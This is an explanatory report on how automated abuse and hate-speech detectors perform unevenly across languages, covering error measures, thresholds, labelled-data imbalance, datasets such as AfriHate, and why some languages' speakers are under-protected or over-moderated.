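# Language imbalance and unequal protection in automated abuse detection

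## What does an abuse detector do, and how can it fail the speakers of a language?

Automated abuse detection uses software to find online posts that insult, threaten, harass or attack people. Companies rely on it because users post far more than human moderators can read. The software learns from labelled data, meaning posts that people have marked as abusive or harmless. Researchers and companies have collected many such posts in English, fewer in a handful of other languages, and almost none in most of the rest.

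When a detector works poorly in a language, a platform may leave up abuse aimed at that language's speakers and take down their harmless posts. How often either happens depends on the labelled data and on how the platform acts on the detector's output.

### The path of one post

Suppose a comment under a news story tells the traders of one ethnic group to leave town while they still can. The platform's software splits the text into words and fragments of words and feeds them to a language model. The model first learned general patterns from a large body of text. Its developers then trained it further on posts that people had labelled, adjusting it to match the labels as closely as they could. The model outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the comment looks more like the posts people labelled abusive.

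The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the detector flags a post. Some systems use two thresholds. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) model a system that allows posts scoring below the lower threshold, flags those scoring above the upper one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Using 738 English posts, they chose thresholds of 0.031 and 0.80, the pair that sent the fewest posts to reviewers while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. If the comment about the traders scored 0.6, it would go to a reviewer.

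Platforms act on a detector's output in different ways. According to *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Facebook hid content that scored above one threshold on a classifier for violence and incitement, and deleted it and issued a warning above a second. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to reviewers. Other sites buy detection as a service. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services and explains that the customer receives scores and has to choose both the threshold and the sanction, which may be an age barrier or a warning label instead of deletion. A platform can also do without a fixed threshold and have staff read the highest-scoring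 posts first, a workflow that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) simulated on Twitter data.

Platforms moderate many posts without human review. Meta's *How technology detects violations* describes most of the company's removals as automatic, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people keep the hardest decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. As a platform automates more of its moderation, more of the detector's errors become the platform's decisions.

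### Abusive, hateful and offensive language

This report uses "abusive language" as the umbrella term. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, use it for anything that could "offend, demean, or marginalize another person", from profanity to threats. Hate speech is a narrower category that covers attacks on people because of a group characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or gender. Offensive language here means profanity or insults that do not attack such a group. The guidelines behind *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) classify a sexual insult as abusive if it is directed at one woman and as hate if it is directed at all women.

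Offensive language is a poor indicator of hate speech. About 55% of the hate speech in *THOS* (2023), a set of labelled tweets, contains no offensive language, and much of the offensive language is not hate speech. Detectors have trouble telling the two apart. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best available models scored as most hateful and found that 38% of them were offensive but not hateful.

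Datasets differ in how they separate hate speech from abusive or offensive language. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats "offensive" as the broadest term, with hate speech inside it. For Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, the annotation guidelines in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) place hate speech under "abusive". For *AfriHate*, a collection of datasets in 15 African languages, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had annotators choose between "hate", "abusive/offensive" and "neutral". A Tigrinya post attacking an ethnic group would therefore be labelled "abusive" in the Tigrinya benchmark and "hate" in *AfriHate*.

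Definitions of hate speech differ partly because of law and custom. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, note that free-speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many other countries define it as targeting minorities in ways that incite violence or unrest. Definitions also differ because researchers want different things from their data. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 17% gave no definition of what they were labelling, 53% adopted an earlier one and 30% wrote their own. They doubt that one complete definition is possible, and would rather have dataset makers state their assumptions.

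How much this matters for comparing languages is debatable. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, assembled datasets in 14 languages and judged most of the definitions broadly consistent. The definitions they list share a core but differ a good deal in scope. The Persian definition covers attacks on political beliefs, social class and appearance, the French and English ones refer to people "typically from minority groups", and the Urdu one includes profanity and insults against individuals. Bokaei and colleagues kept the hate label and counted all other posts, including offensive ones, as non-hate. This made the label names uniform but not the original annotators' judgements, so a lower score in one language may partly reflect a different task.

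### Measuring the errors

Suppose that 100,000 posts in some language include 1,000 abusive ones. A detector catches 80% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 800 abusive posts and 1,980 harmless ones, 2,780 in all.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of abusive posts that the detector flags | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of abusive posts that it fails to flag (one minus recall) | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
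| False-positive rate | Share of harmless posts that it flags | 1,980 of 99,000, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are in fact abusive | 800 of 2,780, or 29% |

Seven in ten of the detector's flags are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, because harmless posts outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all posts in a language that are abusive. If 10,000 of the 100,000 posts were abusive, the same detector would have a precision of 82%. Real prevalence can be lower than the example's 1%. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets are hateful.

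Accuracy is of little use here, because the detector in the example classifies 97.8% of posts correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99%. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of the classes, with each class weighted equally. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. The example detector has an F1 score of 0.42 for the abusive class and 0.99 for the harmless class, where precision is 99.8% and recall is 98%. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.71, compared with about 0.50 for the detector that flags nothing.

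Two detectors can have the same macro-F1 even if one misses far more abuse than the other. A much more cautious detector might catch only 300 of the 1,000 abusive posts and wrongly flag only 118 harmless ones. Its macro-F1 would also be 0.71, although it would miss 70% of the abuse, compared with 20% for the first detector.

All these measures require a chosen threshold. Average precision doesn't, and it measures how well the scores rank abusive posts above harmless ones. To calculate it, one sorts the posts from highest to lowest score, takes the precision at each abusive post, and averages those values. If the only two abusive posts in a list of ten rank first and fourth, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The result approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. Randomly sorting a large collection gives a value close to the prevalence, so an average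 precision of 0.30 would be far above chance in the example but below chance in a test set where half the posts are abusive.

### Two kinds of imbalance

Class imbalance means unequal numbers of abusive and harmless examples within one language's data, while language imbalance means unequal amounts or quality of data between languages. All the datasets that Bokaei and colleagues gathered are class-imbalanced, and they are also imbalanced between languages, ranging from 360,494 posts in English to 5,014 in Malay.

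Either harmless or abusive posts can be the majority in a dataset. In AfriHate, about 60% of the Hausa tweets are neutral, compared with fewer than 5% of the tweets in Twi, a language of Ghana (180 neutral, 3,278 abusive and 443 hateful). These ratios reflect how people collected the tweets, partly by searching for abusive keywords, so they are little guide to how common abuse is in each language.

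Balancing hateful and non-hateful posts within each language does not even out the amount of data across languages. Bokaei and colleagues drew equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts for training, about 4,500 of each where the data allowed it. In Persian they had only about 1,000 hateful training examples, so although the Persian set is well balanced, a model has less than a quarter as many hateful posts to learn from.

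Researchers often call a language in Persian's position, or a worse one, "low-resource", but the term has no agreed definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the term and found four overlapping reasons for applying it: political and economic conditions, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and software, and the community's say over what gets built. Lack of labelled data was the most common single criterion. Here, the term means a language with little digital text and few labelled examples, however many people speak it. Quechua and Amharic, for example, appear in the literature on low-resource languages despite having millions of speakers. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) objects that researchers have applied it to work on Arabic (422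 million speakers) and Bengali (228 million) based on what amounts to a personal scale or a comparison with English.

### Under-protection and over-removal

Under-protection means that a system misses abuse aimed at a language's speakers more often than abuse aimed at other speakers. Over-removal means that it flags or removes harmless posts in a language more often than in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues link under-moderation to a high miss rate and over-moderation to a high false-positive rate. People can also face abuse in a language other than their own, so the protection of a Tigrinya speaker attacked in Amharic depends on the miss rate for Amharic.

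When a detector's scores in a language merely run too high or too low, its speakers suffer more of one failure and less of the other. For example, if every Hausa post scored a little lower than its English equivalent, an English threshold would miss more Hausa abuse and wrongly flag fewer harmless Hausa posts, and a separate Hausa threshold would correct this. Both failures can increase at once when the detector cannot reliably tell abusive posts from harmless ones. Their scores then overlap, and no threshold separates them. Suppose that in a second language the invented detector catches 50% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. With the same 100,000 posts, it misses 500 abusive posts instead of 200 and wrongly flags 4,950 harmless ones instead of 1,980. Moving the threshold can lower one of those numbers only by raising the other.

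Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that the overlap arises mainly because detectors judge a message by its wording and not by what it does. Such a system flags friends who use a slur affectionately, and passes a threat that contains no word it has learned to associate with threats. A model trained on few labelled examples is more likely to make both mistakes, because its training data includes neither the harmless uses nor the unfamiliar forms of attack.

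The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of both failures in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues concede that the best evidence of over-flagging concerns varieties of English, while most evidence of missed harm concerns low-resource languages. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in one system the most over-flagged language was also the least protected. Muhammad and colleagues report that the Global South has experienced both a lack of moderation and wrongful censorship caused by matching keywords out of context.

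An experiment by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues shows that one kind of failure can also increase while another decreases. They trained a detector on English posts, set its two thresholds using English, and then tested it on 3,017 posts, both in English and in a generated version that mixed Tamil and English. The system's decision differed between the two versions for 26.5% of the posts. With the mixed version, the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, and the share sent to human review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. But it let through fewer hateful posts, 1.1% instead of 4.0%. People who write this way would face more wrongful flags and more waiting, but they would lose no protection as long as someone who reads Tamil clears the longer queue. Because software generated the mixed posts, the exact figures may not hold for what people type.

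### What "a language" hides

A single score for a language averages over people who write it very differently. Dialect is the clearest case, and it affects even English. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The large supply of English data did not prevent this because the annotators' labels were biased. Words can also change meaning by region. Muhammad and colleagues found that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a keyword search for abuse returned many harmless Hausa tweets. They also built separate datasets for Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, while Bokaei and colleagues have a single entry for Arabic.

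Many people also mix two or more languages in one message, which is called code-mixing. *LipiMix* (2026) reports that this is routine in Nepali social media and that the Nepali in those messages often appears in Latin letters. Most language software for Nepali, including hate-speech detectors, is built for the Devanagari script. Converters exist, but they were trained on formal spellings and handle colloquial ones such as *manchey*, "person", poorly. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing, calls romanised mixed text the main obstacle for tools built for a native script. Part of the problem is that models split text into fragments, and an unusual spelling produces fragments that rarely appeared together in the training data. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason some developers have switched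 to models that process single characters.

Converting Arabic written in Latin letters into Arabic script can recover much of what the spelling obscures. *A Two-Way Street* cites an F1 score of 76% after automatic conversion and 78% after conversion by hand. These scores are for sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by mood, and abuse may be harder to detect.

Detectors can differ in which script of a language they handle better. Urdu has its own script, Nastaliq, but many users type it in Latin letters as Roman Urdu, which makes up about 18% of the data behind *MUTEX* (2026), a system that marks toxic words in Urdu. MUTEX scored 2.0% lower in F1 on Roman Urdu than on Nastaliq, and 1.4% lower on Urdu mixed with English than on pure Urdu. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found the reverse pattern in general-purpose language models, whose judgements were more consistent on Roman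 Urdu, perhaps because its word fragments overlap with English ones. However, it had only one dataset for each way of writing, one of them labelled for emotion rather than harm, and consistent judgements can still be wrong. Both results could hold, since the two kinds of system learned from different text. A test score for "Urdu" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the script. The Urdu posts that Bokaei and colleagues used, for example, come from a 2020 dataset of Roman Urdu.

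## How unequal is the labelled data between languages, and why?

By most counts, researchers have labelled more posts for hate speech in English than in any other language, but the size of the lead depends on what one counts. The table below compares two counts. The first comes from Bokaei and colleagues, who assembled a corpus in each of 14 languages to test whether a detector trained in one language works in another. The second comes from *From Languages to Geographies* by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), who searched for hate-speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages and kept the 75 documented datasets they could obtain.

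| Language | Posts, Bokaei and colleagues | Posts, Tonneau and colleagues | Datasets, Tonneau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 360,494 | 623,272 | 29 |
| German | 58,025 | 120,085 | 7 |
| Turkish | 52,672 | 151,921 | 6 |
| Bengali | 30,000 | not covered | not covered |
| Spanish | 29,856 | 48,861 | 7 |
| French | 18,072 | 25,486 | 6 |
| Arabic | 15,014 | 478,326 | 12 |
| Indonesian | 13,169 | 14,904 | 3 |
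| Hindi | 8,192 | not covered | not covered |
| Persian | 7,000 | not covered | not covered |
| Malay | 5,014 | not covered | not covered |

By the first count, English has 51 times as many labelled posts as Persian and 72 times as many as Malay. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Persian and Malay posts each come from a single dataset, while the English total appears to combine many. The *English Hate Speech Superset* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, merges all the English hate-speech datasets available in April 2024. An earlier version had 338,072 posts, and the current one has about 360,000.

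Arabic shows how much the choice of datasets matters. It has 15,014 posts in one column and 478,326 in the other, where 403,688 come from a single dataset of tweets by users in Jordan's main cities. Without that dataset, Arabic would have fewer posts than Turkish and German. Including it can put Arabic ahead of English, as in the merged corpora that Tonneau published on Hugging Face, which contain about 449,000 Arabic posts.

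Among the eight languages that Tonneau and colleagues surveyed, English's share of the datasets fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% by 2023. But these are eight of the best-served languages, so the finding cannot be extended to languages such as Tigrinya or Quechua. Tonneau and colleagues also could not retrieve half of the Indonesian datasets they identified, or 38% of the Portuguese ones, which limits what other researchers can use.

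### AfriHate

The largest effort to fill the gap for African languages is AfriHate, which Muhammad and colleagues built with native speakers of 15 languages. Altogether it contains about 90,000 tweets, a quarter of the English total in the first column above.

The tweets date from 2012 to 2023, and the team collected them before Twitter ended free access for academics. Twitter's search tool could filter by language only for Amharic and Tigrinya. For the other languages, the team searched for keywords, hashtags, accounts and locations, then had to identify each tweet's language. Existing software for identifying languages often failed on African social media posts, so they built their own.

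Collection methods varied by language. The team used 626 hateful or abusive keywords for Kinyarwanda and 36 for Swahili. Social media influencers asked their followers to suggest more keywords through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers selected tweets by hand, partly from the profiles of public figures who often posted abuse. The Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin data include posts from older datasets that the team relabelled. In eight languages where a pilot had found too few abusive or too few hateful tweets, annotators first selected tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a larger pool.

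The usual crowdsourcing sites had no annotators for these languages, so the team recruited and trained native speakers. Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the team used the majority label. Annotators also recorded the target of each hateful tweet. About three quarters of the hateful Tigrinya tweets attack people over politics, while 70% of the Swahili ones attack an ethnic group. Detectors for different languages are therefore trained on different kinds of hatred.

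The table gives the size of each dataset, the share of each class, and the scores of AfroXLMR-76L, the best model the team trained. AfroXLMR-76L is a language model built for African languages, and the team trained it further on all 15 datasets together. The paper's class counts conflict with its training and test splits over which of the two Arabic datasets has 1,250 tweets and which has 4,634. The table follows the splits, which are consistent with the weaker scores for Algerian Arabic.

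| Language | Tweets | Hate | Abusive | Neutral | Macro-F1 | F1 for hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 21,092 | 19% | 37% | 45% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 10,599 | 11% | 49% | 39% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Hausa | 6,644 | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Tigrinya | 5,072 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Oromo | 5,032 | 46% | 13% | 41% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Igbo | 5,003 | 5% | 70% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
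| Amharic | 4,958 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Yorùbá | 4,879 | 3% | 54% | 43% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Kinyarwanda | 4,722 | 27% | 24% | 49% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Somali | 4,660 | 8% | 30% | 62% | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 4,634 | 15% | 49% | 36% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| isiZulu | 4,308 | 3% | 43% | 54% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Twi | 3,901 | 11% | 84% | 5% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| isiXhosa | 3,683 | 6% | 42% | 52% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
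| Algerian Arabic | 1,250 | 13% | 62% | 25% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

These scores come from a single training run and average 0.74. Muhammad and colleagues also report an average of 0.78 from five runs, with 0.74 for Yorùbá. The Yorùbá figure is hard to reconcile with that language's F1 of 0.12 for hate, because with one of three classes at 0.12, macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.71 even if the other two are perfect. The class-by-class scores are therefore safer to rely on.

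A dataset of several thousand tweets can still contain very little hate speech. Yorùbá has only 150 hateful tweets and isiZulu 147. The team kept at least 100 tweets of each class for testing, which left at most about 50 hateful tweets for training in either language. The number of examples clearly isn't the only thing that matters, because the model almost never identified Yorùbá hate speech correctly but did well on isiZulu, and it did poorly on Nigerian Pidgin, which has at least several hundred hateful examples. Agreement between annotators doesn't explain the pattern either. Tigrinya and Somali tied for the lowest agreement, 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, but the model's F1 for hate was 0.85 in Tigrinya and 0.33 in Somali.

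Muhammad and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, giving them instructions and a few labelled examples instead of training them on the full data. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, did best, with an average macro-F1 of about 0.71 when given 20 examples. It was much better than the trained model at finding hate speech in Yorùbá (0.53) and much worse in Hausa (0.41). Because of the risk of false positives, the team asks that nobody use models built on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers review what such models flag.

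### Why a dataset's abusive share is not prevalence

Abuse is so rare that annotators labelling a random sample of posts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Dataset makers therefore search for abusive posts, and the proportion of abuse in a dataset depends on their search method.

Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 posts are abusive in each of two languages. In both, researchers collect posts that contain words from a list of insults, and the list matches 400 of the abusive posts. In the first language, the words have few innocent uses and also match 0.2% of the harmless posts, or 198, so the dataset is 67% abusive. In the second, the words often have an innocent meaning, like *aboki* in Hausa, and match 2% of the harmless posts, or 1,980. That dataset is only 17% abusive, even though abuse is equally common in both languages. Both datasets also lack the 600 abusive posts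 that contain none of the listed words, so a detector trained on either one has no examples of such abuse.

Some real datasets are far more lopsided. *Hate Lingo* (2018) collected English tweets that contained a known hateful expression, mentioned another account and used a word such as "you". This produced 28,318 tweets, and annotators judged 97.8% of a sample of them to be hate speech. Dataset makers may also aim for an even split. One set of Indonesian Instagram comments in the survey by Tonneau and colleagues has 286 hateful and 286 harmless comments.

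The larger Indonesian dataset that Bokaei and colleagues used was 42% hateful before they rebalanced it (5,561 of 13,169 tweets), whereas the estimated average prevalence on Twitter is 0.29%. The dataset includes only tweets on which all three annotators agreed, which removes borderline cases and may also change the ratio. The AfriHate figures of 58% for Tigrinya and 3% for Yorùbá come from different searches and reflect different political events in the years those searches covered, so they don't show that Tigrinya speakers post more hate than Yorùbá speakers.

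### Which countries the posts come from

Even a large corpus may represent only some of a language's speakers. Tonneau and colleagues located the users whose tweets appear in English, Arabic and Spanish datasets, using location tags and the places given in user profiles. Most of the English-language users were in the United States and the United Kingdom. Users in Jordan dominated the Arabic data, and users in Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish data. Relative to their numbers of speakers, India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented in the English data; Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in the Arabic data; and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in the Spanish data.

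Part of the reason is that Twitter supplies most of the data and its users are concentrated in certain countries. For English, the mix of countries in the datasets closely follows the mix on Twitter (a correlation of 0.99). The correlation is much weaker for Spanish (0.43) and Arabic (0.21), where dataset makers often chose a country on purpose, as with the large Jordanian dataset and another team's search for hate speech using Chilean slang.

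This kind of gap can cause both under-protection and over-removal within one language. Tonneau and colleagues note that the Fulani, an ethnic group, are a major target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain. A detector trained mainly on American and British posts will have had few examples of attacks on them to learn from. Conversely, the Spanish verb *fregar* can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador, so a detector trained on posts from Spain might flag harmless Ecuadorian ones. These are predictions from the make-up of the data, and Tonneau and colleagues did not measure the errors.

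Annotators may also come from a different place than the posts they label. In one English dataset of 80,000 tweets, 48% of the annotators were from Venezuela. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets documented the origins of both posts and annotators, and these at least partly matched. None of the English datasets documented both, so nobody can tell how often their annotators were judging posts from a culture they didn't know.

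The country figures are more reliable for Arabic than for English. Tonneau and colleagues could locate the people who wrote 52% of all posts in the Arabic datasets, 27% in the Spanish ones and only 8% in the English ones. People who share their location may also differ from those who don't. American and British users probably do dominate the English datasets, because the pattern closely matches Twitter as a whole, but the exact extent is uncertain.

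### Why so little data exists for some languages

One cause is that there is less text to label in languages other than English. Das, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the languages used on major platforms and found that use drops steeply after English on all of them. Specialists regard even some widely spoken languages as low-resource, including Swahili (about 100 million speakers), Maghrebi Arabic (88 million), Tamil (80 million) and Quechua (8 million).

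For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who work on these languages about the obstacles they face. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered how participants collected and labelled data and built models. Twelve participants were at universities. Others worked for start-ups, for firms that sell moderation tools, or on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

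Interviews can show how a problem arises, including inside companies that publish little about their work, but not how common it is or how much of the gap it explains. Shahid and colleagues found some participants through other participants' contacts, and only three participants specialised in Quechua. The study also had no comparison group of people building detectors for English. The researchers describe the accounts as a "partial perspective".

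#### Control of the data

Participants' most concrete complaint was that platforms hold the posts and decide who may study them. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts, and X and Reddit have restricted access to their posts. TikTok gives access only to researchers in the United States and Europe, which excludes most people studying Swahili or Tamil where those languages are spoken.

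According to a professor in Tanzania, people used the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred during the Kenyan election of 2007–08, but had switched to phrases from a popular song by the 2022 election. The professor said researchers could not trace this change because they had neither the old posts nor the new ones. Some participants turned to copying posts by hand or asking people to donate their WhatsApp messages, but this was slow and the datasets were often too small to train a model. Others gave up studying online abuse in their region.

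Many of these restrictions also apply to researchers working on English, so they alone cannot explain why English has more data. Timing probably matters more, because when platforms closed off access, researchers working on English already had hundreds of thousands of labelled posts to reuse, while those working on many other languages were just starting. AfriHate depended on an access scheme that no longer exists.

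#### Money

A participant who had worked at Meta said its safety team gave priority to the United States because the company earned most of its revenue in Western markets. The participant added that European markets mattered to the company and that Europe also had strong regulation. This explanation comes from one former employee. It fits what other participants said about underfunded annotation, but confirming it would require Meta's internal budgets.

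Lack of money also limits researchers outside the companies. A lecturer in Peru said Quechua speakers were willing to label posts for free, but nobody could hurry volunteers, so labelling even part of a dataset took months. A Quechua linguist who approached Google about building better text collections said the company proposed unpaid work. Teams that could not pay specialists often relied on undergraduates, and had no mental health support for them while they read abuse.

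A large dataset can be built without corporate money, as the one of 403,688 labelled tweets from Jordan was. Beyond the funding problem, Shahid and colleagues trace the shortage of data to colonial rule, which suppressed local languages and left them with less written and digital text. They support this with historical scholarship. The interviews are evidence of present-day obstacles, but they can't establish how much of the shortage colonial rule caused.

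#### Tools designed around English

Participants also argued that more data would not be enough, because standard software handles their languages badly. Most models split words into fragments based on how often sequences of letters occur together. This works well for English, which has plenty of text and fairly simple word forms, but Quechua builds long words from many meaningful parts. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines a root meaning "speak" with one ending for the future and another for emphasis. With little Quechua text to count, the software cuts such words in the wrong places, and the model learns from meaningless pieces. The linguist reported much better results from a tool that follows Quechua grammar.

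Some systems reduce each word to its root before analysing it, which can hide abuse. A Tamil researcher gave the example of a word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, which the software shortens to a root meaning "sprout", so the model does not flag it. Claims like this are easier to check than claims about motives, because anyone can run the software on a list of words.

English-centred tools also affect which posts enter a dataset. Language-identification software often confuses Tamil mixed with English with similar mixtures of Kannada or Telugu, so Tamil researchers spend part of their annotation budget on sorting posts by hand. To save money, researchers often run a toxicity or sentiment detector over their collection and have people label only the posts it rates as negative. A Swahili researcher found that Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, applied American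 standards. Calling someone "dawg" is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya. If the detector rates such an insult as harmless, the post never reaches an annotator, and the new Swahili dataset lacks the same insults that the English-trained tool misses.

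## What does a skewed ratio of abusive to harmless examples do to a detector?

Dataset makers have to search for abuse, so the share of abusive examples may range from very low in one language's labelled data to almost 100% in another's. A detector trained on either kind of data leans towards the larger class, because guessing that class is usually right. If 5% of posts are abusive, a detector that flags nothing is 95% accurate. Its F1 score is 0.97 for the harmless class and 0 for the abusive class, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

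### How the ratio shifts the scores

A detector's score reflects both how typical a post's wording is of abuse and how common abuse was in the training data. Bayes' rule shows how the two combine. Write A for abusive, H for harmless and x for the wording of a post:

P(A | x) = P(x | A) × P(A) / P(x)

P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one removes P(x):

P(A | x) / P(H | x) = [P(x | A) / P(x | H)] × [P(A) / P(H)]

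The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that a post with this wording is abusive. They equal the likelihood ratio (how many times more likely the wording is in abusive posts than in harmless ones) multiplied by the training odds (the number of abusive examples per harmless one).

Suppose a post's wording is ten times as likely to appear in abusive posts as in harmless ones. For a detector trained on equal numbers of each, the odds that the post is abusive are 10 to 1 and the score is 10/11, or 0.91. For a detector trained on posts of which only 5% were abusive, a ratio of 1:19, the odds are 10 to 19 and the score is 10/29, or 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform flags the post only if it uses the first detector, although both detectors learned the same thing about the wording.

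| Abusive to harmless posts in training | Score if the wording is 10 times likelier in abuse | Score if it is equally likely in both | Score if it is 10 times likelier in harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:19 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1:1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 19:1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The bottom row is realistic for some languages. In AfriHate's Twi data, hateful and abusive tweets outnumber neutral ones by about 21 to 1. A detector trained only on those tweets would tend to flag even posts whose wording clearly suggests they are harmless. Such a shortage of harmless examples leads to over-removal, whereas a shortage of abusive ones leads to under-protection.

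In this idealised case, changing the threshold is enough to repair the detector. The detectors in all three rows rank posts in the same order, so they have the same average precision. Lowering the threshold of the 1:19 detector from 0.5 to 0.05 would make its decisions identical to those of the 1:1 detector. Real detectors are harder to repair because they have to estimate the likelihood ratio from examples. If a language has few abusive examples, that estimate is poor and the detector ranks some posts in the wrong order, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

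These scores are not the probability that a post on a real platform is abusive. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, on average, 0.29% of tweets are hateful. At that rate, a tweet whose wording is ten times as likely to appear in hateful tweets as in other tweets has only about a 3% probability of being hateful.

### Evidence from trained detectors

Oguntade (2026), in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, trained detectors for polarised posts, which stereotype or vilify an opposing group, a task close to hate speech detection. In the English data, 36% of posts were polarised. Without a correction for the imbalance, macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.72. Oguntade says the models collapsed into predicting the majority class, but a model that always predicted that class would score only 0.39, so the collapse must have been partial.

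In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual language model on small samples from a dataset in which 88% of the English posts are offensive. When trained on 50 or 200 English posts, the model repeatedly ended up labelling every post as offensive, the majority label. With 500 posts, it no longer did so. Training was steadier in French and Arabic, where 80% and 73% of the posts are offensive.

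Ren and colleagues conclude from this and related experiments that class balance affects performance in a new language more than the distance between languages does. When they trained one model on all three languages, its macro-F1 was higher where the classes were more balanced, with English lowest (0.51 to 0.54) and Arabic highest (0.65 to 0.68). But the comparison covers only three languages, and macro-F1 tends to fall as one class in the test data becomes rarer. A detector that classified 80% of each class correctly would have a macro-F1 of 0.77 at the Arabic ratio and 0.68 at the English one. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the model were equally good in both languages.

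An older comparison has similar problems. In the 2019 HASOC shared task, a contest in which teams built detectors from the same data, 39% of the English training posts were abusive, compared with 11% of the German and 53% of the Hindi ones. Saha, Mathew and colleagues (*HateMonitors*, 2019) won the German contest, but their F1 for abusive posts was only 0.36 in German, compared with 0.59 in English and 0.76 in Hindi, which they blamed on the imbalance. But the German data also had far fewer abusive examples than the Hindi data (407 against 2,469), and a smaller share of its test posts were abusive (16% against 46%), which by itself changes F1. A cleaner experiment would use one language and vary the number of harmless training posts while keeping the number of abusive ones and the test set fixed.

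### When a model learns the language as a cue

Developers often train one model on several languages at once. If half the posts in one language's data are abusive and only 5% in another's, the language of a post helps to predict its label. A model can recognise the language from almost any word, so it can reduce its training error by learning different starting odds for each language. A post whose wording is ten times more likely in abusive posts than in harmless ones would then score 0.91 in the first language and 0.34 in the second. A single threshold of 0.5 would flag the post only in the first language, so the two groups of speakers would be protected unequally.

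Training data often combines languages with different shares of abusive examples, so a detector can use the language itself as a cue. *Model and Evaluation* (2023) uses a collection of tweets in five languages in which hate speech is much rarer in the Polish data than in the rest. In AfriHate, 95% of the Twi tweets are hateful or abusive, compared with 38% of the Somali ones, and the best model was trained on all 15 datasets together. Bokaei and colleagues largely removed the cue by balancing the classes within each language, so their scores do not measure the effect of the original ratios.

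Ordinary testing does not expose the problem. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of detectors for fake news and sarcasm, points out that if developers split one dataset into training and test posts, any shortcut that works on the training posts also works on the test posts. A tendency to call Twi posts abusive would raise the score on a test set where 95% of Twi posts are abusive, but on a real platform it would wrongly flag many harmless posts.

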